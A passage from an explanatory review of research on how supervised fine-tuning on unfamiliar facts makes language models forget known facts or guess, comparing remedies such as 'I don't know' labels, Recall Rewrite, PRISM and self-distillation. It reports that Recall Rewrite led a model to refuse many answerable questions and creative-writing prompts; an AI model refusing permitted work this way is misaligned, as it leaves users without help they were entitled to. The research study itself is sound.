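Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the change. But Højmark and Scheurer saw lower scores on standard tests in some of their models, and between 2% and 10% of the outputs from one model, gpt-oss-120b, ended in gibberish. Sutradhar and Roger's 25 facts were all false, and false facts of this kind often include an invented theorem or effect. Documents about real events might do less damage.

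### Sorting facts by what the model already knows

Ordinary SFT gives a model much less text about each fact, often a single question and its answer. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how this affects the facts the model already has. They used PaLM 2-M, a Google base model from 2023, and simple questions from EntityQuestions.

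They first had to find out which answers the model already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each containing four other questions of the same type with their answers. With each prompt, they recorded the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token, and 16 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. This produced 170 answers per question, which they sorted as follows.

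| Category | 10 most probable answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not needed | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not needed | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
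| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

"Unknown" means only that the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts, 160 of which were random samples. A model with a 1% chance of answering correctly in each sample would still get all 160 wrong about 20% of the time. Some Unknown facts may also be stored in the weights but very hard to recall, like those that Gekhman and other colleagues later found with probes in *Inside-Out*. The category is still useful in practice, because the fine-tuned models never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right, whatever the training data.

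An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that did not match and found that 90 were wrong. The other 10 paraphrased the reference or differed from it in how specific they were, so a few known facts were probably put in the wrong category.

### What happens as the model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size, with the same mix of question types but different shares of Unknown facts. The test questions were about other people, places and things, so the training data did not contain their answers. The researchers measured accuracy throughout training, up to 50 passes through the data, by which time the model answered every training question correctly. They also recorded when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes; ending training at that point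 is called early stopping.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones (the paper's term for the other three categories combined). At the early stopping point, it had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it learned the rest, its accuracy on the test questions fell.

The training sets with more Unknown facts had fewer Known ones, which could itself have lowered accuracy. To check, the researchers removed the Unknown examples and trained on what remained. With early stopping, this made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained with Unknown examples did worse than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown examples. Models trained only on Known facts lost very little from the extra training, so the extra training alone did not cause the damage.

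A simple linear formula fits the results fairly well:

$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

In the formula, accuracy is a percentage, $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Once the model has learned the whole training set, the formula gives an accuracy of 44.2% if every example is Known and 28.6% if every example is Unknown. The formula explains 86% of the variation in accuracy.

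The damage extended to types of question absent from the training data. For example, training the model on answers it didn't already know to "Where is this place located?" made it worse at "Who founded this company?" Accuracy fell by at most about 6 percentage points on new types of question, compared with about 14 on the types used in training.

### Training on facts the model half knows

The researchers also trained the model on 6,142 examples from a single category at a time. The table gives the model's accuracy on the full test set and, after 50 passes, on the test questions that the base model had known best. "Natural mix" contains the categories in their usual proportions.

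| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes | MaybeKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% | 68.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| Natural mix | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% | 61.7% |

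Training on Unknown facts did the most damage. With early stopping, the model trained on these facts still got 95.6% of the HighlyKnown questions right, meaning those the base model had answered correctly with all ten prompts. After 50 passes through the training data, it got only 55.8% right. Across the 10,481 test questions, the model gave about 1,420 fewer right answers on HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown questions after the extra training, and about 200 more on the others.

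Fine-tuning on MaybeKnown examples gave higher overall accuracy than fine-tuning on HighlyKnown ones, the facts that the model knows best. With early stopping, MaybeKnown examples raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions from 60.1% to 69.9%, with almost no loss on HighlyKnown ones. The natural mix did equally well with early stopping, so including some MaybeKnown examples may be enough.

The training made the model more reliable at recalling answers it could already produce some of the time, but the model gained almost nothing on facts it had never been able to produce. More reliable recall is a real improvement in factual anchoring, and it fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that many errors come from failed recall.

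In a preliminary experiment, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the examples were Unknown and replaced each Unknown answer with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Of all questions, it got 36% right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% when it had trained on the real answers. The new labels therefore prevented about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions, but also lost about 7 right ones. Accuracy on the questions the model answered did not fall with further training.

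### How far the result extends

Gekhman and colleagues use "hallucination" for a wrong answer to a question that the model could previously answer. Except in the "I don't know" experiment, the models always gave an answer, so any question they could no longer answer correctly produced an error. The experiment therefore measures damage to recall and provides little evidence of how often a chat model that is free to abstain would make things up. The results also don't show whether the model had lost the facts, had trouble recalling them or had learned to guess, and each might need a different remedy.

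Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, now outdated, on short questions without access to documents. They didn't test long answers, where facts are much harder to sort into categories. Developers also don't usually train for 50 passes, and they mix factual questions with many other tasks. This mix makes early stopping harder, because different tasks may reach their best results at different times.

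The harm from an Unknown example may also depend on its form. Gekhman and colleagues gave the model one bare question and answer for each fact, while Slocum and colleagues gave it tens of thousands of varied documents. The second approach also seems to have side effects, judging by the 34.3% figure for invented names, but the two experiments measure different things, so we can't use them to determine which approach does more damage per fact.

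### Recall and false confidence appear together

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed a small model from the start of its training on biographies of invented people. The biographies, based on Allen-Zhu and Li's, gave each person six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The researchers tested the model on new wordings, so it couldn't succeed by reciting the training text.

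The model learned in three phases. It first learned how common each attribute was in the whole population. Its performance then plateaued for a time almost proportional to the number of people, before it began to learn which attributes each person had. During the plateau, the model was learning to connect an attribute to the person's name. Attention patterns determine which earlier tokens a model draws on. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already learned to make this connection, the plateau disappeared.

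When the model began to recall facts about the people in its training data, it also began to make overconfident predictions about people it had never seen. Zucchet and colleagues call these predictions hallucinations. Suppose birthdays are spread evenly over 12 months. A model with no information about individuals gives each month a probability of 1/12, for a loss of about 2.5. If it instead gives a wrong month a 90% probability for someone it has never seen, and spreads the rest evenly over the other months, its loss rises to about 4.7.

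This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are usually well calibrated. The difference may be that the biographies, like a small fine-tuning set, describe a fixed set of people, so overconfidence about anyone else doesn't raise the training loss. Large-scale pretraining keeps introducing new names, so the same overconfidence should raise the loss there.

Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on facts about new people, which quickly corrupted its stored facts about the original ones. Their standard model has only 44 million parameters, so the damage may occur at a different speed in large models, but the damage itself is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' results.

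### Keeping facts through later training

Developers usually fine-tune a model more than once, so the model has to retain facts added in one round through the next. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 2,000 facts that were new to the models, until both answered every one correctly. The researchers then trained the models on a second dataset and tested them again on the original facts.

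Accuracy on facts from TriviaQA fell from 100% to an average of 39.8% after the model was trained on a second set of facts, and to 4.3% when that second set was LAMA. Average accuracy was lowest, at 13.5%, when the original facts were random eight-character codes, which have no connection to anything else the model has learned. Accuracy fell even when the two sets of facts did not overlap.

Training on chat, code or maths generally did less harm, and the models kept 57.9% of the TriviaQA facts on average. But they kept 87.6% after training on one set of maths problems and only 9.4% after another, so knowing that the next round of training contains no new facts is not enough to predict how much a model will forget.

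In another test, Chen and colleagues mixed 10% of the original facts into a second round that contained no new facts. Accuracy on all the original facts was 83.9%, compared with 40.1% without the mixing. Relearning only the repeated facts would have raised it to about 46%, so the mixing also improved accuracy on facts that weren't repeated. This suggests, as Chen and colleagues infer, that the model had stored these facts but could not recall them. But because the mixing took place during the second round, it may instead have prevented the facts from being erased.

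When the second round contained new facts, repeating 10% of the old ones didn't bring accuracy above 60%. Mixing in unrelated text worked better in the worst case, raising accuracy on the random codes from 13.5% to 53.2%. The models still lost almost half of the codes they had learned perfectly, so trainers who add facts by fine-tuning need to retest those facts after each later round.

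## Why fine-tuning damages known facts, and the methods that reduce the damage

Gekhman and colleagues found that as a model learns new facts, it gets worse at questions it could already answer, but they did not establish why. There are two main explanations. According to the behavioural account, training on answers that the model doesn't know teaches it to guess. According to the interference account, the weight changes that store a new fact also disturb facts the model already stores. If the behavioural account is right, trainers should change the answers in the training data. If the interference account is right, they can keep the answers but need to control how training changes the model.

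### Learning to guess

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, put forward the behavioural account in a 2023 talk, which The Decoder summarised. He described a pretrained model as a network of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns those facts into answers. Suppose the training data pair the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns to answer from its stored facts. But if the question is about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has never learned that it is *Solo*, the same training teaches it to give answers that its stored facts don't support.

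Schulman expected the same problem when another model writes the training answers, as one did for Alpaca. He predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to hallucinate more often, because it knows less than ChatGPT. He recommended adding examples in which the model expresses uncertainty or challenges a false premise. But the people who write the examples seldom know what the model knows, so he thought fine-tuning could teach the model how to express doubt, while reinforcement learning would have to teach it when to express it.

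### Copying the unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a more precise version of this idea. When a model can't connect a training question to its answer, it can still lower its loss by learning what the answers to such questions usually look like. The best guess that ignores the question altogether is

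$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in\mathcal D_{\text{unf}}}-\ln P(s_i)$$

where $\mathcal D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples and $s_i$ is the training answer to example $i$. The solution gives each answer the share it has among those examples. For instance, if 30% of the unfamiliar questions about birthplaces have the answer "London", the best blind guess gives London a probability of 30%. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is that a model learns this guess during fine-tuning and falls back on it whenever it meets another unfamiliar question.

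They tested this on Llama 2 7B, first with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the right option a low probability. They built two training sets that differed only in their unfamiliar questions. The right answers to these were spread evenly over A, B, C and D in one set, and split evenly between B and C in the other. Both fine-tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards 50% B and 50% C.

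A second experiment used TriviaQA to compare three models. The first was trained on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained on "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often instead as familiarity fell. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned without regard to familiarity, and it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

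The third model is the key control because it shows that the benefit comes from matching the labels to what a model knows. The experiment also suggests that Schulman was too pessimistic about supervised fine-tuning, which can teach a model when to abstain if trainers first test its knowledge. Kang and colleagues point out that their hypothesis covers wholly unfamiliar questions, whereas users often ask about things a model partly knows.

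Partial knowledge is a particular problem in long answers. If a model has learned half the facts in a biography, "I don't know" is a poor replacement for the whole text, and writing a suitable shorter version takes a lot of work. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning for long answers, and found that the reward model, which scores the answers, also makes a blind guess about unfamiliar statements. It rated them as correct when all its unfamiliar training examples were correct, and as false when those examples were all false.

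To make the reward model more likely to score answers too low than too high, the researchers trained it on answers sampled from the same Llama model, which were mostly wrong on unfamiliar subjects. With this reward model, 64% of the facts in generated biographies were true, compared with 53% with an ordinary reward model and 47% after SFT alone. For summaries of books and films, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%. The answers also became vaguer. For the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model's answer included an invented yellow dog and an owner called Jimmy, while the answer from the model trained with the new reward model described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

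### Keeping training answers within the model's knowledge

Several methods try to match the training data to what the model knows. R-Tuning, from 2023, first tests the model on the training questions and then teaches it to say when it is unsure. Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" experiment was similar, and it removed far more wrong answers than right ones.

Another method, FLAME, has two stages. The first, SFT, replaces human-written answers to questions that call for factual knowledge with the base model's own answers, on the assumption that these stay within its knowledge. The second uses preference training to favour factual answers.

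*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares FLAME's SFT stage with three other ways of restricting the training answers. One, UNIT-cut, keeps the human-written answers but removes claims that have a low probability under the base model. Another, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the base model's own answer, as FLAME does, but checks each claim against Wikipedia and removes unsupported ones.

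Recall Rewrite, the paper's main proposal, tests whether the base model can recall each claim in the original answer. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits the answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that agrees with it and at most two get one that contradicts it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. For example, if an answer says that Jon Fosse won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and was born in Haugesund, but the base model can recall only the prize, the new answer will leave out his birthplace.

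The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. About 79% of the factual claims in the original answers counted as known. They tested each fine-tuned model by asking for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. They also used WildHalu, a test that covers 500 people, places and other subjects, about half of them without Wikipedia pages. The table's counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the published figures.

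| Training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Unsupported claims in biographies | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME's SFT stage | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
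| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

FLAME's first stage did not help here. A base model's own answers contain false claims, and training on these may reinforce them. Recall Rewrite removed the most errors, but when asked for biographies, the model gave about half as many supported claims and refused half the requests. UNIT-cut removed nearly a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones, so it may be the better choice for users who want detail.

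Becker and colleagues' main score, FActScore, counts a refusal as a perfect answer. By that measure, Recall Rewrite improved the biographies from 34.1% to 76.4%. Without refusals, the averages are about 34% and 52%. Even this comparison overstates the improvement, because the people Recall Rewrite declined to write about were mostly those the ordinary model got wrong.

The method also causes over-refusal. UnknownBench contains equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. In one of its three parts, the unanswerable questions have invented concepts in place of the original nouns. The Recall Rewrite model refused 79% of these, compared with 51% for the ordinary model. But the published scores imply that it also refused about 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. False refusals also roughly doubled in the other two parts, to between 22% and 27%. In a separate test of instruction-following,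 the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing, which carried little risk of factual error.

The rewritten training data contained refusals, so the model might simply have copied those. To test the effect of the other answers, Becker and colleagues built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers. The sets were meant to differ only in the share of known facts in the ordinary answers.

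| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

This is some of the best evidence for the behavioural account. All three models trained on the same number of refusals, yet refusals almost disappeared when the other answers required facts the model didn't know. Training on answers with half their claims unknown did about as much harm as training on answers with all their claims unknown, so a small amount of filtering may achieve little. The comparison has some weaknesses. It used one starting model and one collection of prompts, and the answers with only known facts were longer, averaging 16.5 claims against 12.6 for those with only unknown facts.

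In a second model, OLMo 3 7B, Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 37.3% to 47.3% in biographies and from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu. The method takes a lot of computation because every factual claim needs five questions and ten answers, and Becker and colleagues say that large training sets would require a more efficient version.

### Lowering confidence in doubtful claims

Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, leave the training answers unchanged and alter the loss instead. They first mark the words in each answer that state facts, and give each sentence a risk score between 0 and 1 that is higher when its claims have less support. A sentence that relies on an earlier one takes over the earlier sentence's score if that is higher. PRISM then penalizes high confidence in the risky factual tokens:

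$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_t \alpha_t\left[-\ln(1-p_t)\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the training token at position $t$, and $N$ is the number of factual tokens. The weight $\alpha_t$ equals the risk score where the penalty applies and is zero elsewhere. The term in brackets is about 0.7 when $p_t$ is 0.5 and about 4.6 when it is 0.99, so the penalty falls mainly on tokens that already have a very high probability. The SFT loss still pushes the same probability up.

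The penalty applies only if the training token is the model's first choice and would still be after PRISM moved part of its probability to the alternatives. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 90% and the runner-up 5%. At a risk score of 0.2, PRISM would lower the token to 72% and raise the runner-up to 14%, so the penalty applies. At 0.8, the token would fall to 18% and the runner-up would overtake it at 41%, so the penalty does not apply. A token with the highest possible risk score never receives the penalty, which is odd for a method meant to discourage confidence in risky claims.

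PRISM raised the average score on three factual tests slightly, from 74.0% to 74.5% for Qwen3-4B, from 73.0% to 75.7% for Qwen3-8B and from 71.5% to 72.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The half-point gain for Qwen3-4B could easily be due to chance, because two of the four values of $\lambda$ that the researchers tried on that model scored slightly below ordinary SFT.

They also tested two earlier methods. SEAL adds a special token that lets the model reject a training answer that doesn't match its knowledge, and NOVA drops training examples that are unfamiliar to the model. Both came within a point of PRISM on Qwen3-8B, but NOVA scored 67.2% on Llama, below ordinary SFT. All three factual tests gave the model reference text, so they measure how well it uses documents and provide little evidence about whether PRISM makes it less likely to guess from memory.

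### New facts that disturb old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue for the interference account in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so they are measuring a kind of forgetting.

The experiments used simple questions about countries, capitals, and the languages and origins of works of art. Most of them trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The training set contained 8,000 facts that the base model reliably knew and 8,000 that it never got right, and the test covered other facts that it reliably knew. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format and got 93% of the test questions right. As it then learned the new facts, its accuracy fell by about 15 points. A model trained only on the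 known facts stayed at about 96%, so learning the new facts, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the damage.

Accuracy fell more on facts that the model had known less securely. On questions it had answered correctly with some prompts but not others, accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%. Training only on known facts also reduced accuracy on facts the base model had produced only occasionally, from roughly 16% to below 5%, whereas the mixed training set left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practising easy recall may make difficult recall harder.

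One way to limit the damage is to stop the model from learning the new facts. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which draws on information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. When the researchers trained only the attention parts, the model still learned the question format but only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on the test facts stayed at 93.1%. Training only the feed-forward parts gave nearly the same results as training the whole model. An appendix to the paper claims that training all the attention parts is not enough to prevent forgetting, but the paper's tables contradict this.

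Freezing is useful when fine-tuning is meant to teach a style or a format. A developer who wants to add facts needs another method.

### Self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues' main remedy for this case is self-distillation. They train the model for one pass on known facts only, then save a frozen copy, called the teacher. The model, now called the student, goes on to train on known and new facts together, with an extra penalty when its predictions on the training text move away from the teacher's. For each token, the loss is

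$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}+\lambda\tau^2\sum_v t_\tau(v)\ln\frac{t_\tau(v)}{p_\tau(v)}$$

where $t_\tau(v)$ and $p_\tau(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$ at temperature $\tau$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers used $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.5$.

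It may seem strange that a student can learn a new fact while being held close to a teacher that doesn't know it. The calculation is easiest with $\lambda$ and $\tau$ both equal to 1. If the training answer is $a$, the loss for that question is lowest at

$$p(v)=\frac{\mathbf 1[v=a]+t(v)}{2}$$

where $\mathbf 1[v=a]$ is 1 for the training answer and 0 for every other token. Suppose the training data place an unfamiliar town in Greece, while the teacher gives Greece a probability of 10% and Italy 40%. The student does best by giving Greece 55% and Italy 20%. Greece becomes its first choice, but the other countries keep their relative probabilities. Ordinary SFT would push Greece towards 100% and everything else towards zero.

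The table compares self-distillation against freezing and against two established ways of limiting forgetting, LoRA and elastic weight consolidation (EWC). LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. EWC penalizes changes to the weights that seem to matter most for existing knowledge. The LoRA and EWC rows each show the best setting the researchers found.

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on known test facts |
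|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention parts only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Ordinary SFT, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, accuracy ended about 2 points below its 93% peak, compared with 15 points without it, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which ended at about 95% with self-distillation and 85–86% without.

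Kaplan and colleagues also applied the penalty to only 76 tokens at each position. When these were the teacher's most probable tokens, forgetting was about 3 points. When they were chosen at random, it was about 10 points, the same as with ordinary SFT in that experiment. Applying the penalty to only the teacher's most probable tokens therefore seems to be enough to reduce forgetting.

### A test on ordinary instructions

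In practice, fine-tuning data seldom consist of isolated facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction data and tested it on 229 facts that the base model had recalled well. They used another model to rate the quality of the fine-tuned model's responses to 200 instructions from AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following.

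| Model | Accuracy on known facts after training | Responses preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary SFT | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention parts only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

The paper reports a drop of 7.4 points for ordinary SFT, measured from a mid-training peak of 86.9%. Measured from the base model, the drop was 2.6 points, or about six questions. Ordinary SFT reached the peak after three of the five passes, so stopping there would have preserved the facts at least as well as either remedy. The preference scores vary by one or two points between runs, so self-distillation's small lead over ordinary SFT isn't meaningful. The test is still encouraging, because both remedies kept facts stable until the end of training and responses improved, but it is much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

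### Similar names do the most damage

Kaplan and colleagues' best evidence for interference comes from an experiment with invented places. Some names combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers assigned each place a country and trained the model on between a thousand and a million of these facts. The model learned all of them with either type of name.

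At a million facts, the name-like places reduced accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while the random identifiers reduced it by at most 4 at any scale. The countries made little difference. When the researchers replaced them with invented names or random labels, accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with random identifiers.

They also tested two intermediate types, made by replacing one or two pieces of a name-like place with random ones. They measured how similar each type was to real cities by comparing the base model's activations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

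| Type of name, 10,000 facts | Similarity to real cities before training | Drop on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results count against a third explanation, that the model runs out of room and new facts push out old ones. If so, a million random identifiers should have done about as much damage as a million name-like places. But the name-like places contain pieces of real names, so the test can't separate the effect of similar meaning from that of similar spelling.

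Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the list of activations that represents it, and each answer $y$ has a direction $u_y$. If $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$, the memory $W$ and the score of answer $y$ are

$$W=\sum_x u_{f(x)}k_x^{\top},\qquad s_y(x)=u_y^{\top}Wk_x$$

The model gives the answer with the highest score. One step of training on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ adds $\eta(u_a-\bar u)k_j^{\top}$ to the memory, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer direction under the model's current prediction. The score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ then changes by

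$$\eta\,\bigl[u_y^{\top}(u_a-\bar u)\bigr]\,\bigl[k_j^{\top}k_h\bigr]$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects' keys. Suppose that training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1. If keys have length 1 and Bergadena's overlap with Milan is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.7. If Italy had been ahead by only 0.5, the model would now put Milan in Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, Greece's score for Milan would rise by only 0.1, and the model would still put Milan in Italy.

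To add up the effect of $M$ new facts, the paper approximates the random part of the changes with a normal distribution and obtains

$$\Pr[\text{forget }h]\approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right),\qquad S_h=\sum_{j=1}^{M}(k_j^{\top}k_h)^2$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function, $m_h$ is the correct answer's lead over its closest rival and $d$ is the number of activations in a key. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts and their overlap with old ones, and decrease when the model is more confident of the old fact. The larger losses on less securely known facts fit this prediction. The account also suggests why self-distillation works better than penalties on weight changes. The disturbance appears in the scores of rival answers, which self-distillation restrains directly, while a general penalty on weight changes takes no account of which old facts overlap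 with the new ones.

If we use the measured similarities directly as overlaps, the formula wrongly predicts that the random identifiers cause more forgetting than the name-like places. At an average similarity of 0.45, a million random identifiers give an $S_h$ of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places give at most 10,000, even if every overlap is perfect. But the identifiers caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the name-like places caused a drop of 10.3 points. Part of the measured similarity may be common to everything the model represents and cause no interference. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it is best to treat it as an explanation of the general pattern.

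The model's activations for known places during training give more direct evidence. They changed by about 5% in all conditions as the model learned the question format. The change then grew to about 11% with ordinary SFT on name-like places, but stayed near 5% with random identifiers or with self-distillation on name-like places.

### When the model stops attending to the name

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at how much attention the model gives to the name in a question. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a field of study and a university. Before fine-tuning, they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of them, keeping half of those for the test and using the rest as known training examples. The other 1,000 people remained unknown to the model.

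In one experiment, the researchers replaced all the known examples of one attribute with unknown ones, so that every training question about, say, universities concerned an unknown person. The model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the test group. It fell less on the other attributes and on real facts from Wikidata. Even a few unknown examples did serious harm when the training set had no known examples of the same attribute, but they did much less when it had some. Counting the new facts in the whole training set may therefore not be enough, and trainers also need to check that every type of question includes some facts the model knows.

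As performance fell, the model's attention to the person's name fell too. This fits Kang and colleagues' hypothesis well. If the training questions are all about people the model doesn't know, the name doesn't help it predict the answer, and a guess based on the usual answers works just as well. The model may then go on ignoring names when asked about people it does know.

It is less clear that lower attention causes the errors. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values, accuracy improved on both the affected attribute and the Wikidata questions, even though attention to the names in the Wikidata questions fell further than it had without the penalty. The researchers point out that ordinary training on known facts increases attention to names, and that the penalty suppresses this increase. Still, attention to names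 can't fully explain the model's accuracy.

Their remedy, KnownPatch, puts known examples at the end of training. When the last 20% of the examples were known and the rest were unknown, accuracy on the test group came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples together throughout training worked less well. Even 5% known examples at the end helped, and some of the benefit extended to attributes that the added examples didn't cover. Chen and colleagues found that later training can make a model forget recently learned facts, so trainers who use this method should also check that the model still remembers the new facts.

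Dang and colleagues also examined how the damage spreads between tasks that require some reasoning about the people. They trained the model on one task with unknown people and tested it on reworded versions and on different tasks about the same attribute. Accuracy fell by 25.6 points on the original task, by 16.6 to 18.8 points on tasks with similar wording, whether or not the meaning was the same, and by 5.9 to 6.7 points on tasks with different wording. Similar wording mattered much more than similar meaning. This is another reason to suspect that spelling contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' results with name-like places.

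### Whether the two accounts conflict

Kaplan and colleagues argue that their experiment with invented places counts against the behavioural account. Fine-tuning on either type of name trained the model to give answers it hadn't known, so if this alone caused the damage, the random identifiers should have been just as harmful. But the test used real places that the model knew well, while the behavioural account mainly concerns questions that a model can't answer. A model could correctly say that Milan is in Italy and still make up a country for a village it has never encountered. The experiment shows that a habit of guessing does not by itself destroy well-known facts, but fine-tuning may still have taught the model that habit.

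A random identifier is also easy to recognise, so the model could learn to guess only when it sees one and treat real names as before. Name-like places make this distinction harder, so under the behavioural account we would also expect them to cause more damage. The changes in activations and the success of self-distillation are better evidence for interference than the difference between the two types of name.

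Becker and colleagues' main comparison can't show which account is right, because removing unknown claims from the training data removes both the new facts that could interfere and the examples that teach guessing. Their experiment with a fixed number of refusals is more informative, because interference might explain why a model forgets facts about a person but doesn't readily explain why it stops refusing to write about people it never knew well.

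Each account probably explains different errors, and a developer may need both remedies. Self-distillation protects what the model already knows, but there is no reason to expect it to teach the model to abstain. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, the teacher had trained only on questions with answers, so staying close to it would preserve any tendency to answer everything. Matching "I don't know" labels to the model's knowledge teaches it to abstain on unfamiliar questions, but adds no facts. A useful next experiment would combine the two methods and test the model on facts it knew before, facts it has just learned and facts it has never seen.

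All these experiments used fairly small models. Kaplan and colleagues, Becker and colleagues, and Xu, Zheng and Song used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and Dang and colleagues repeated their key tests on models of up to 32 billion. According to the memory formula, models with more activations per token should forget less. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues' 7- and 8-billion-parameter models ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts, while their 1.5-billion-parameter model ended about 18 points below. Three models are too few to estimate how much the leading systems would forget.

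## Preference training, reinforcement learning and the reward for guessing

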